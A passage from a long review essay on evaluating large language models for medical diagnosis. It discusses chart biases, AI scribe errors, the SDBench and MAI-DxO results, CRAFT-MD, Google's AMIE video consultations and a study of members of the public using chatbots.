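The point about specialty is good, and only a test with emergency doctors can answer it. The point about purpose is weaker here, because all 76 patients were ill enough to be admitted. A habit of suspecting serious disease should therefore have hurt a reader's accuracy less than it would among everyone in the waiting room.

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science*, argues that the scoring rewarded long answers. In the management vignettes, one question offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests. In one of the case conferences, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". The comparison with physicians on the management vignettes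 also relied on scores from an earlier publication. Rewarding long answers is a serious problem for the 89% figure, but it explains much less about the emergency results, because everyone there had the same limit of five diagnoses. (The letter says that the model put the right diagnosis first in 67.1% of triage cases, but that figure counts the right diagnosis anywhere among the five.) On 101 of the case conferences, the model beat a physician baseline even when only the first diagnosis counted.

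Two weeks before the *Science* paper, Rao and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested 21 models through the stages of a case. The models were accurate on final diagnoses but poorer at producing a differential, as HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) describes early, open-ended reasoning as what AI still cannot do well. Rao's study seems to contradict the *Science* paper, but both may be right, because Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for naming the one disease the patient turned out to have. A list can include that disease and still omit others that a careful doctor would want to exclude.

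The *Science* paper accepts several of the objections in advance. It calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept and acknowledges that emergency decisions often depend more on urgency and immediate treatment than on the diagnosis. Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model might name the right disease and still suggest needless tests that expose the patient to harm. Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, defends a narrower claim in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He says the models' skill at diagnosis is not an artefact of vignettes, because it holds up on real clinical data.

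The evidence supports that claim for one hospital, but nobody yet knows which patients the model tends to misdiagnose. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the errors might be concentrated among old people, people who don't speak English or people with unusual symptoms. The study was too small to show whether they are, with only 25 failures at triage.

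### Long stays and summaries

An emergency record covers a few hours. Rodman conceded in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Such a record contains hundreds of results that conflict because the patient's condition has changed. Hager and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only the first result of each laboratory test. The Finnish study shows that models can find a fact in a fairly long record, but deciding which of 30 potassium levels still matters is a different task.

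Long records are also where a machine could help most, since a busy doctor has no time to read them. Michigan Public describes a patient with a pulmonary embolism who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug had stopped working. The model's output pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, as a possible cause, and this was correct. A doctor with the old diagnosis in mind could have made the same inference, but it is hard to recall such a detail at the right moment.

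Evidence on whole records from ordinary practice is still limited. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, published in October 2026, cites a review of LLMs in children's medicine and surgery which found that nearly all the studies analysed existing text retrospectively and hardly any had tested a model at a second hospital or in a working clinic.

The evidence on summaries is better, and summaries matter because the next reader often sees little else. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) compared summaries written by physicians and by a language model for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated their overall quality about equally. The model's summaries averaged 2.9 errors, including omissions, and the physicians' averaged 1.8.

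Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because nothing in the text looks wrong. If a summary of Mrs Dale's chart said she had a fractured hip, her doctor would see the mistake at once. But if it left out her knee operation, the doctor would read a sensible account of a woman with heart failure who is short of breath.

### The clinician's suspicion inside the chart

Panthagani's last objection applies well beyond one study. The emergency team questioned and examined the patients and ordered the tests, and the model only read the resulting chart. A chart therefore reflects what the staff were thinking as well as the patient's condition.

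In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted who would be alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether someone had ordered the test was related to survival, whatever the result. For 174 tests, they also compared the result with the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and how often staff repeated the test. The timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of them.

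A doctor who orders a white cell count at three in the morning is worried about the patient, usually with good reason. The worry may come from the patient's colour or a nurse's remark, and a program can benefit from it even if the chart mentions neither.

A doctor's decision to order a test can strongly affect a program's estimate, even without the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 breathless patients have a clot in the lung. Doctors order a D-dimer test for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 patients with an order, 40 have a clot, or about 30%. A program with access to the order can therefore raise its estimate of the chance of a clot from 5% to about 30% before the laboratory tests the sample. Without an order, the estimate falls to about 1%, because only 10 of the remaining 865 patients have a clot.

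Those 10 are the patients whose doctors overlooked the clot. They most need a second opinion, but the program rates a clot as less likely in them because no test was ordered. Mrs Dale could easily have been one of them. In the veterans' hospitals that Ly and colleagues studied, doctors tested for clots less often when the triage nurse's note mentioned heart failure, so a program that had learned to rely on their test orders would have made the same mistake.

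Researchers know about the problem and try to clean their data. Hager and colleagues dropped patients whose written history named the disease, deleted the radiologists' conclusions and replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with blanks. But they kept the radiologists' findings, which in 83% of the appendicitis cases stated that the appendix was enlarged, dilated or full of fluid, leaving little to diagnose. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* acknowledges that hospital summaries may still make a diagnosis obvious after cleaning. Even the triage records at Beth Israel had a field for the nurse's "presumptive diagnosis".

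A doctor's suspicions are hard to remove from a written history because they shape which questions the doctor asks. A doctor who suspects appendicitis asks whether the pain began near the navel and moved to the lower right, while one who suspects a kidney stone asks about blood in the urine. The recorded answers then hint at the suspected disease even if it is not named. Given only the written history, Decision2Care ranked the true disease first in 71.4% of runs, choosing among 12 diseases and "none of these". But a clinician had already chosen the questions, as with the vignettes in the early ChatGPT test.

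A system that relies on other people's work also repeats their errors. In the four cases where Decision2Care was confident but wrong, Bao and colleagues traced each mistake to a single imaging report.

The comparison between o1 and the two physicians is still fair, because they read the same charts and could pick up the same hints. It shows that a program can diagnose from notes others have written at least as well as some specialists. The 81.6% at admission doesn't show how well the program would do if no team had seen the patient first. The graders also didn't score the ward team's own first diagnosis, so readers can't tell how much the model added to a chart that may already have contained the answer.

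### Copied text, unperformed examinations and notes written by AI

Charts also contain things that are out of date or never happened. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed more than 100 million notes from one American health system and found that half of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Staff copy for good reasons, since an allergy recorded yesterday still applies today, but a copied sentence doesn't show when it was first written. If the surgeon writes in a letter that Mrs Dale is taking a blood thinner and five later notes repeat it, the six statements are still only one piece of evidence, and all six are wrong if she stopped taking the drug on the fifth day.

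Some notes describe examinations that nobody performed. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl et al., 2019) compared the notes of nine emergency doctors in training with what observers saw them do. The notes on 180 patients recorded 1,429 examinations of body systems, such as the heart or the abdomen, and the observers could confirm 53% of them. Audio recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the systems the doctors claimed to have asked about. Observers may miss a quick glance at a patient's skin, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Templates that fill in a normal examination with one click are a likely cause, and American doctors had a motive to use them because payment rules at the time rewarded longer notes.

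For a diagnostic program, such an entry is worse than a missing one. "Calves equal, no swelling" counts against a clot and rules out three possible points on Mrs Dale's Wells score. If the phrase came from a template, the program has ruled them out without evidence. An experienced colleague might recognise the stock wording and ignore it. A program could learn to do the same, but only from data on which examinations really took place, and hospitals don't keep such data.

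Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and have an LLM draft the note. These could preserve remarks like Mrs Dale's about her tablets, which a doctor might not think worth typing, but they also introduce errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that an LLM had written from consultation transcripts. About 1.5% contained something the transcript didn't support, and the clinicians classed 44% of those errors as major. The notes also left out 3.5% of the transcript sentences that the clinicians checked for omissions.

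If 1.5% of sentences contain an invention and the errors are independent, a 25-sentence note has a 1 − 0.985²⁵, or about 31%, chance of containing at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would leave more notes clean. The 1.5% is also an average over 18 ways of setting up the model, and the better ones made fewer mistakes. Human authors aren't perfect either, as the nine trainees show.

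A scribe can record only what somebody says aloud. If the doctor looks at Mrs Dale's neck veins without saying so, the note may omit the examination, which is the reverse of the template problem. Another risk arises when one model writes the note and a similar model diagnoses from it. The second model has no independent record of the consultation, and because it resembles the first, it may well miss the first one's mistakes.

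### A test without the clinician's contribution

The easiest improvement would be to add a baseline. Researchers could give one program the full record and another only a list of the tests staff ordered and when, with the results hidden. If the second did nearly as well, most of the first one's accuracy would come from the clinicians' decisions about which tests to order and when. Bao and colleagues came close to this. When they removed the results of two pancreas tests, Decision2Care's accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. But removing a result also hides the fact that somebody ordered the test. Keeping the order and hiding only the result would show which of the two the program had relied on.

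Another approach is to collect the same information from everyone. If every breathless patient had the same blood tests and answered the same printed questions, the choice of tests and questions could not reveal what a doctor suspected. A hospital could do this for a few hundred patients, although it would cost money and some of the blood tests would be unnecessary. The study would still test only how well AI interprets the data it is given, and a good doctor's advantage may lie in asking questions or ordering tests that are not on the list.

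The most demanding design would give the program and the doctor separate access to each patient. Both would start from the complaint in the patient's own words, then ask questions and request tests without seeing each other's notes. Researchers would compare their answers with the diagnosis reached after several months of follow-up. This trial would test more than diagnosis from the record, because choosing which questions to ask is a separate skill.

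The closest example so far comes from K Health, which offers medical consultations by video. Its program asks a patient about 25 questions in about five minutes, reads the electronic record and gives advice before the visit with the doctor begins. Shahriar examines the company's study of 461 visits, mostly for complaints such as coughs and urinary infections, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*. Expert judges rated the program's advice optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases, compared with 79% for the doctors' final decisions.

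The program gave its advice without the notes of the visit, so it couldn't draw on the doctor's reasoning about the current illness, though it could use older entries in the record. Other features of the study favoured the program. The judges knew which advice came from it, and eight of the authors worked for the company. Most importantly, the researchers left out the 21% of otherwise suitable visits in which the program's confidence was too low for it to give an answer, while the doctors couldn't skip the cases they were unsure about. Shahriar, a physician, also wonders why the judges disagreed so widely about such simple complaints, which suggests that the reference standard was unreliable.

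According to UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, the program followed treatment guidelines more consistently than the doctors did. The doctors did better when the patient's symptoms had changed over time or when the case needed a physical examination. A five-minute questionnaire before the visit could not capture those changes or provide examination findings.

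## Choosing the next question or test

A program that reads a patient's chart works with facts that other people decided to collect. Deciding what to find out is a different skill from interpreting what is already known. A radiologist might spot every clot on lung scans and still be a poor judge of which patients need a scan.

Choosing the next question or test lies between the record task and the bedside task. A program can do it entirely in writing, by typing a question or ordering a test, so it needs neither a camera nor hands. But the chart is nearly empty at this stage, so the program can't use the suspicions that a full chart would contain. *DxDirector*, a paper about an LLM designed to start from a vague complaint, points out that models that need complete information leave physicians with a heavy workload between the complaint and the diagnosis.

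### What an answer is worth before anyone has it

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have disease A or disease B, and a finding occurs in 90% of people with A and 10% of people with B. Among 100 patients like this, 45 of the 50 with A have the finding, and so do 5 of the 50 with B. If her patient has it, the odds move from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of A. If not, they move to 90:10 in favour of B. A finding that occurs in 80% of people with either disease doesn't change the odds, because 40 patients with A and 40 with B would have it. Even an alarming finding such as a high fever doesn't help her choose between two infections that cause it equally often.

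Written with odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after the finding = odds before × (share of A patients with it / share of B patients with it)

The fraction is 9 for the first finding and 1 for the second.

The doctor has to choose a question before she knows the answer, so she has to average over the answers she might get:

value of a test = sum over all results r of P(r) × U(r) − U(now) − cost

Here P(r) is the probability of a result, U(r) is the patient's expected outcome if the doctor makes the best decision after seeing it, and U(now) is the expected outcome if the doctor makes the best decision without the test. If only naming the right disease matters, asking about the first finding raises the doctor's chance of being right from 50% to 90%. The question is then worth 40 extra correct diagnoses per 100 patients, minus the burden of asking.

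The same question can be useless for another patient. If the doctor is already 95% sure of A, a "yes" raises that to 99% and a "no" lowers it to 68%, so she would name A as the diagnosis either way. But if B is a clot in the lung, a "no" raises the chance of a clot from 5% to 32%, and she should order a scan. The value of a question therefore depends both on how well the answer tells the diseases apart and on what the doctor could do with it.

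Programs have made calculations of this kind for decades. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces such programs to a 1968 system for kidney disease and reports that some reached expert level. They spread slowly because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease. An LLM has learned rough versions of many of these probabilities from text. It can also suggest a question that no programmer listed, such as whether Mrs Dale finished her tablets.

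### A test in which the diagnostician has to ask for every fact

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built SDBench, a benchmark for this skill. It uses 304 case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, from the same series that supplied the hardest vignettes for o1-preview. In most earlier tests, the model received the whole case at once. In SDBench, the diagnostician, whether a doctor or a program, starts with two or three sentences. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood.

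At each turn, the diagnostician can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. For example, it politely refuses an order for "blood work" but gives the result if the diagnostician orders a blood count.

The published cases lack results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. At first the gatekeeper answered "not available" to requests for these tests, but diagnosticians could infer from this that they were pursuing the wrong line of investigation. Microsoft therefore had it invent realistic results that fit the rest of the case, without revealing that they were invented.

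Another LLM grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 of the answers. They disagreed with the LLM on five and thought it was too strict on four of those.

Each round of questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs $300, and each test costs roughly what a large American health system listed for it in 2023. These prices discourage a diagnostician from ordering every available test.

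### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's own entrant, MAI-DxO, has an existing LLM play five doctors who discuss the case. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little. Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees on the next step.

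One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's model o3 pointed to antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a brain-wave recording, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. When the same model played the five roles, in the first round it considered poisons available in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795. The gatekeeper disclosed that the patient had drunk it as soon as the panel asked, but a real patient might well have denied it.

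These are the main results from the 2025 preprint:

| Diagnostician | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, without reference works | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels using o3, answers combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

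The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best of them got 41% right. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the programs' scores cover all 304. The programs tended to do better on those 56, so this difference doesn't favour the programs. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have simply memorised the answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, spent slightly less than the physicians and was right more than twice as often, so ordering too little doesn't alone explain the physicians' low scores.

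The five roles cut o3's spending by 40% and raised its accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, though the accuracy gain could be due to chance. Weaker models had more room to improve, and accuracy rose by an average of 11 points across models from several companies.

### The version in *Science*

*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026. The new version added results with OpenAI's GPT-5, a comparison with physicians who could look things up, and a second set of cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians were right in 36% of the journal cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives the breakdown for GPT-5:

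| Diagnostician, journal cases | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with reference works | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO using GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO using GPT-5, with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The system doesn't seem to have got worse, although the new headline figure of 83% is lower than the preprint's 85.5%. The 85.5% came from several panels combined, and the closest equivalent to the new figure is probably the 81.9% that a single panel achieved with o3.

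Most of the lead over physicians comes from the base model. GPT-5 with a plain prompt was about 43 percentage points ahead of physicians with reference works, and the panel's five roles added another 4.3. The panel again had a larger effect on cost, which it cut by 35%. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that diagnosis costs less when the system plans it than when doctors do. That is true of the version with a budget, which cost less than half as much as the physicians with reference works, but the ordinary version cost about $700 more per case than those physicians.

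One case in the paper shows how the panel can help. A patient had been falling over for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that fell out. According to 凤凰网, plain GPT-5 concentrated on nerve damage, ordered one test after another and finally attributed the illness to a combination of factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's earlier stomach bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit. It considered scurvy, a severe lack of vitamin C, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. GPT-5 surely had information about the signs of scurvy in both runs, so the difference must lie in how it pursued the clues. Still, the system's developers chose to present this case, and the average gain of 4.3 points is a better guide to how often the panel makes a difference.

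The emergency cases are a better test of ordinary medicine. On 325 of them, MAI-DxO was right about 80% of the time and physicians about 47%. Its 33-point lead is smaller than its 47-point lead on the journal cases, mostly because the physicians did better. The lead is still large, so it can't depend entirely on rare diseases.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, the benchmark's web page, that the second set of cases comes from a hospital database called MIMIC and that the cases resemble discharge summaries. This is a weakness because such summaries can make the diagnosis obvious. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (2023), by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, describes the database's emergency section, which covers about 425,000 stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. This is the same hospital where o1 outdid two physicians at diagnosing from emergency records,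 so much of the best evidence on LLMs and diagnosis comes from one place.

### Patients who all have something to find

All 304 journal cases were eventually diagnosed, and none of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one. In these cases it helps to keep looking for something unusual, but a family doctor whose patient complains of tired legs usually does better to stop early. A program could score 83% on SDBench without being able to tell when to stop.

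The invented results may also make heavy testing look better than it is. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis, but they couldn't check whether an invented blood result matched what the patient's blood would have shown. Real tests sometimes give false alarms. If 20 unnecessary tests each have an independent 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A gatekeeper that keeps its inventions consistent with the case probably produces fewer false alarms than a real laboratory, so a diagnostician who orders too many tests spends more money but is seldom misled. This can't explain most of the system's lead, though, because the version with a budget was nearly as accurate at much lower cost.

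The comparison with physicians is harder to judge. Seventeen of the 21 in the preprint were primary care doctors and the other four were hospital generalists. In practice, they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist, which the benchmark didn't allow. They worked alone through a text chat, spent about 12 minutes on each case, and were told to finish as many cases as they could, which may have encouraged guessing. Letting physicians look things up raised their accuracy from 22% to 36%, and specialist colleagues would presumably have raised it further. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. The answer depends on where the system would be used. The benchmark makes roughly the right comparison for a patient whose only alternative is a single generalist in a remote clinic, but it overstates the system's advantage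 for a patient already at a large teaching hospital.

### Separating good questions from good interpretation

SDBench scores a diagnostician on the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it, so a low score could mean that a physician asked the wrong questions or that she asked the right ones and misinterpreted the findings. To tell which, researchers could give GPT-5 only the findings that physicians had collected and ask for a diagnosis, and give physicians the findings that GPT-5 had collected. If GPT-5 did as well with the physicians' findings as with its own, the physicians had asked good enough questions and their weakness was interpretation. If its accuracy fell close to the physicians' accuracy, they had failed to collect the findings needed for a diagnosis.

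Comparing plain GPT-5 with the panel comes closer to isolating the effect of question choice, because the underlying medical knowledge is the same in both. But Dr. Challenger may improve the interpretation of findings as well as the choice of the next test.

Another approach is to compare a program's orders with what hospital staff did. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares its program, MIRA, with hospital records that include the laboratory tests and scans requested in each patient's first 24 hours. It also compares MIRA with ten physicians who worked on cases under the same conditions. Hospital records can show whether a program makes the same choices as the staff, but they are a poor way to judge whether it makes better ones. If Mrs Dale's doctor had never thought of a clot, a program would have been right to order a D-dimer even though the record didn't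 include one.

### Delay, danger and real patients

In the simulation, a biopsy result arrives as quickly as a pulse reading, and the patient's condition doesn't change in the meantime. Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for the other burdens of testing, and acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider pain, risk and waiting time. For an unstable patient, waiting time can be the most serious of these. Suppose a scan would take an hour and reveal which of two treatments is right. The scan is clearly worth doing if the patient is stable, but if her blood pressure is collapsing, an hour without treatment may do more harm than starting the likelier treatment at once and switching later if it proves wrong. A system that has learned to choose tests by price could get this wrong, because price is not a reliable guide to speed.

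Microsoft plans to run its next study at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to KSL, it will test whether MAI-DxO can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare the system's assessments with ones that physicians make independently, and that patients will deal with the system directly. It would then have no hints from a doctor's notes. Microsoft had not given a start date when it announced the study.

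Dominic King, who heads the company's health unit, told Reuters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Patients also don't answer questions the way the gatekeeper does. It replies in precise clinical language and can draw on the whole case, while patients may forget details or misunderstand a question because they are frightened or in pain.

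## Taking a history by conversation

Real patients are less reliable than the gatekeeper in Microsoft's benchmark, so taking a history requires more than choosing good questions.

### The parts of an interview

The interviewer has to find out what the problem is, which may not be what the patient mentions first. Then she asks questions to test her hypotheses. If she suspects a clot, she asks Mrs Dale about operations, long journeys and pain in the calf, and each answer affects what she should ask next. She also has to notice what the patient has left out. *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?* (Štajduhar, 2026) gives the examples of a symptom that nobody mentioned and a medicine that the patient stopped taking without anyone recording it. Finally, she has to judge how far to trust the answers, because patients forget dates, guess at causes, play down how much they drink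 and sometimes lie.

The wording of a question affects how reliable the answer is. Suppose 30 of 100 patients on blood thinners have stopped taking them. If the interviewer asks "Are you taking your tablets?", the 70 who are taking them say yes, but 15 of the 30 who have stopped might also say yes. Then 15 of the 85 reassuring answers, or 18%, are false. Suppose the interviewer instead mentions that these tablets upset many people's stomachs, and asks how many the patient missed last week. If only three of the 30 now claim to have taken them all, about 4% of the reassuring answers are false. A skilled interviewer asks the second question and still allows for the chance that a reassuring answer is false.

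A text chat is a good test of finding the complaint and following hypotheses, because both happen in words. It only partly tests whether the interviewer notices omissions. A reader can see that Mrs Dale hasn't mentioned her tablets, but not that she looked away when the subject came up. A chat can also test whether the interviewer spots contradictions, but it hides most hesitation and all facial expressions. In most experiments there is little to catch, because the patient is a program or an actor with a truthful script.

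### Programs that question simulated patients

The cheapest way to test an interviewer is to have another program play the patient. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, did this in a test called CRAFT-MD. They gave one LLM a vignette and told it to answer questions in everyday language. The model they were testing asked about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it was confident of a diagnosis. Most of the 2,000 vignettes came from questions for the American medical licensing exam. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the models tested:

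| What GPT-4 had to work with | Correct, choosing from four options | Correct, without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A one-paragraph summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

When GPT-4 chose from four answer options, its accuracy was 19.3 percentage points lower if it had to ask for the facts instead of reading them. Summarising the conversation recovered 4.2 points, so GPT-4 had some trouble combining facts scattered over many messages. It probably lost most of the other 15.1 points because the relevant facts never came up. Asking questions still helped, raising its accuracy without answer options from 13.3% to 26.4%.

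Some of the facts were missing for reasons other than poor questioning. One vignette describes blisters that stayed whole under light pressure and broke under firmer pressure. Few patients would report this, and the researchers had not told the model to ask about examination findings. The test therefore probably exaggerates how badly GPT-4 interviewed.

GPT-4 is also long out of date. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) introduces a newer test with 3,000 simulated patients who are meant to behave more realistically and come from 21 medical departments. Such tests are useful only if a program that does well with simulated patients also does well with real ones.

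### Patient actors and Google's AMIE

The best-tested program for medical conversations is Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) describes how the first version learned partly by practising on simulated patients and receiving automatic feedback. In the main experiment, patient actors played 149 scenarios in text chats with AMIE and with primary care physicians, without knowing which they were talking to. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors did on 24 of 26.

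The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they are more used to seeing or hearing their patients than to typing. A later version of AMIE could also take in images during the chat. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested this version in 105 scenarios. An actor played each scenario once with AMIE and once with a physician, who still had to type.

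In August 2026 Google published a fairer comparison, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, by Nagda, Lee and colleagues. Actors played 100 scenarios in video calls with AMIE and with ten American primary care physicians. The physicians kept their cameras off because AMIE has no face, but they could see and hear the patients.

This version of AMIE has three parts that run at the same time. One talks to the patient, usually replying within about three seconds, and looks only at the last five seconds of video. Another maintains the list of possible diagnoses and sets goals for the conversation, such as finding out exactly when a chest pain began. The third records what it sees and hears over a longer period, so that AMIE can still take account of a dry cough from the start of the call at the end. Other physicians then scored the consultations, partly against a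 checklist written for each case:

| Measure | AMIE by video | Physicians by video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 98% | 90% |
| History taking | 86% | 78% |
| Observing and guiding an examination | 74% | 47% |
| Average length of the conversation | 8.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The difference in top-three accuracy could be due to chance, but the others in AMIE's favour were statistically significant. AMIE took a better history in about the same time, so its advantage didn't come simply from asking questions for longer. Unlike Microsoft's benchmark, the set also included patients whose complaint had cleared up and who had no disease. The physicians scored low on examination partly because of habit. They tended to keep asking questions, whereas AMIE told the patient which movements to make, perhaps because physicians normally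 examine people in person.

Physicians did worse than AMIE when both interviewed patient actors by text chat. They did no better than AMIE when they could see and hear the patient, though the two studies used different doctors and scenarios. An earlier idea was to find the source of clinicians' advantage by limiting doctors to text chat and seeing whether the advantage disappeared, but physicians had no advantage in either study.

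Nagda and colleagues also tested AMIE by text on the same 100 scenarios, and its diagnoses were about as good as by video. They suggest that a good question can often make up for a missed visual cue. The scenarios may also have been too easy to show a difference, since AMIE was already close to the maximum score. A harder scenario might have the patient name one medicine while holding up a bottle of another.

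In separate tests on short clips, AMIE scored 88% for recognising behaviour that indicates pain, but only 29% for recognising emotional state and 24% for tremor. It sometimes detected a problem but didn't act on it, as when the sound was poor and it didn't ask the patient to fix it. The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition. They tended to prefer the physicians for building rapport, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

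### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied people who, unlike actors, had not been trained to follow a script and answer an interviewer's questions. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. The ten scenarios included a common cold, a pulmonary embolism and bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering.

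Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs available in 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. On their own, the models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

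The transcripts show that accuracy was lost at two stages. First, the models often failed to suggest a relevant condition, mainly because they lacked facts that were in the scenario. On average, they mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, which meant a loss of about 26 percentage points. At least another 34 points were lost when people left a correct suggestion out of their answer. The models raised about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were relevant, so people were hardly better at picking out the good suggestions than someone choosing at random.

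Only the 26-point loss concerns history taking. The larger loss occurred because people failed to use good advice. A program that sent its conclusions to a doctor would not depend on the patient in the same way.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to see why the models lacked information. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed, and in seven of these the user added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. One person seems to have held back facts to test the model's suggestions.

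Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter, so they ask. The three models were general chatbots that mostly let the user lead the conversation, whereas AMIE's developers designed it to interview patients. The study is therefore strong evidence that people volunteer too little information, but weaker evidence about whether a program that interviews them properly could get the rest of it.

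The participants also differed from patients in ways that could change the result in either direction. They had all the facts in writing, which should have made it easier to give a full account. But they weren't ill, and they earned £2.25, so they had less reason to take care. The models tested are more than two years old, although Bean and colleagues think it's unclear whether better ones would help real users more.

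The study also casts doubt on simulated patients. When an LLM played the participant, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. Simulated participants and people also did well in different scenarios. The simulated participants were unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. A high score on a test like CRAFT-MD is therefore a poor predictor of how a program will do with people.

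### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The best evidence about real patients comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, *The Lancet*, October 2026). The study tested AMIE between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose records many of the other studies use. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE by text from home up to five days beforehand. AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, without extra medical training, and had no access to their medical records.

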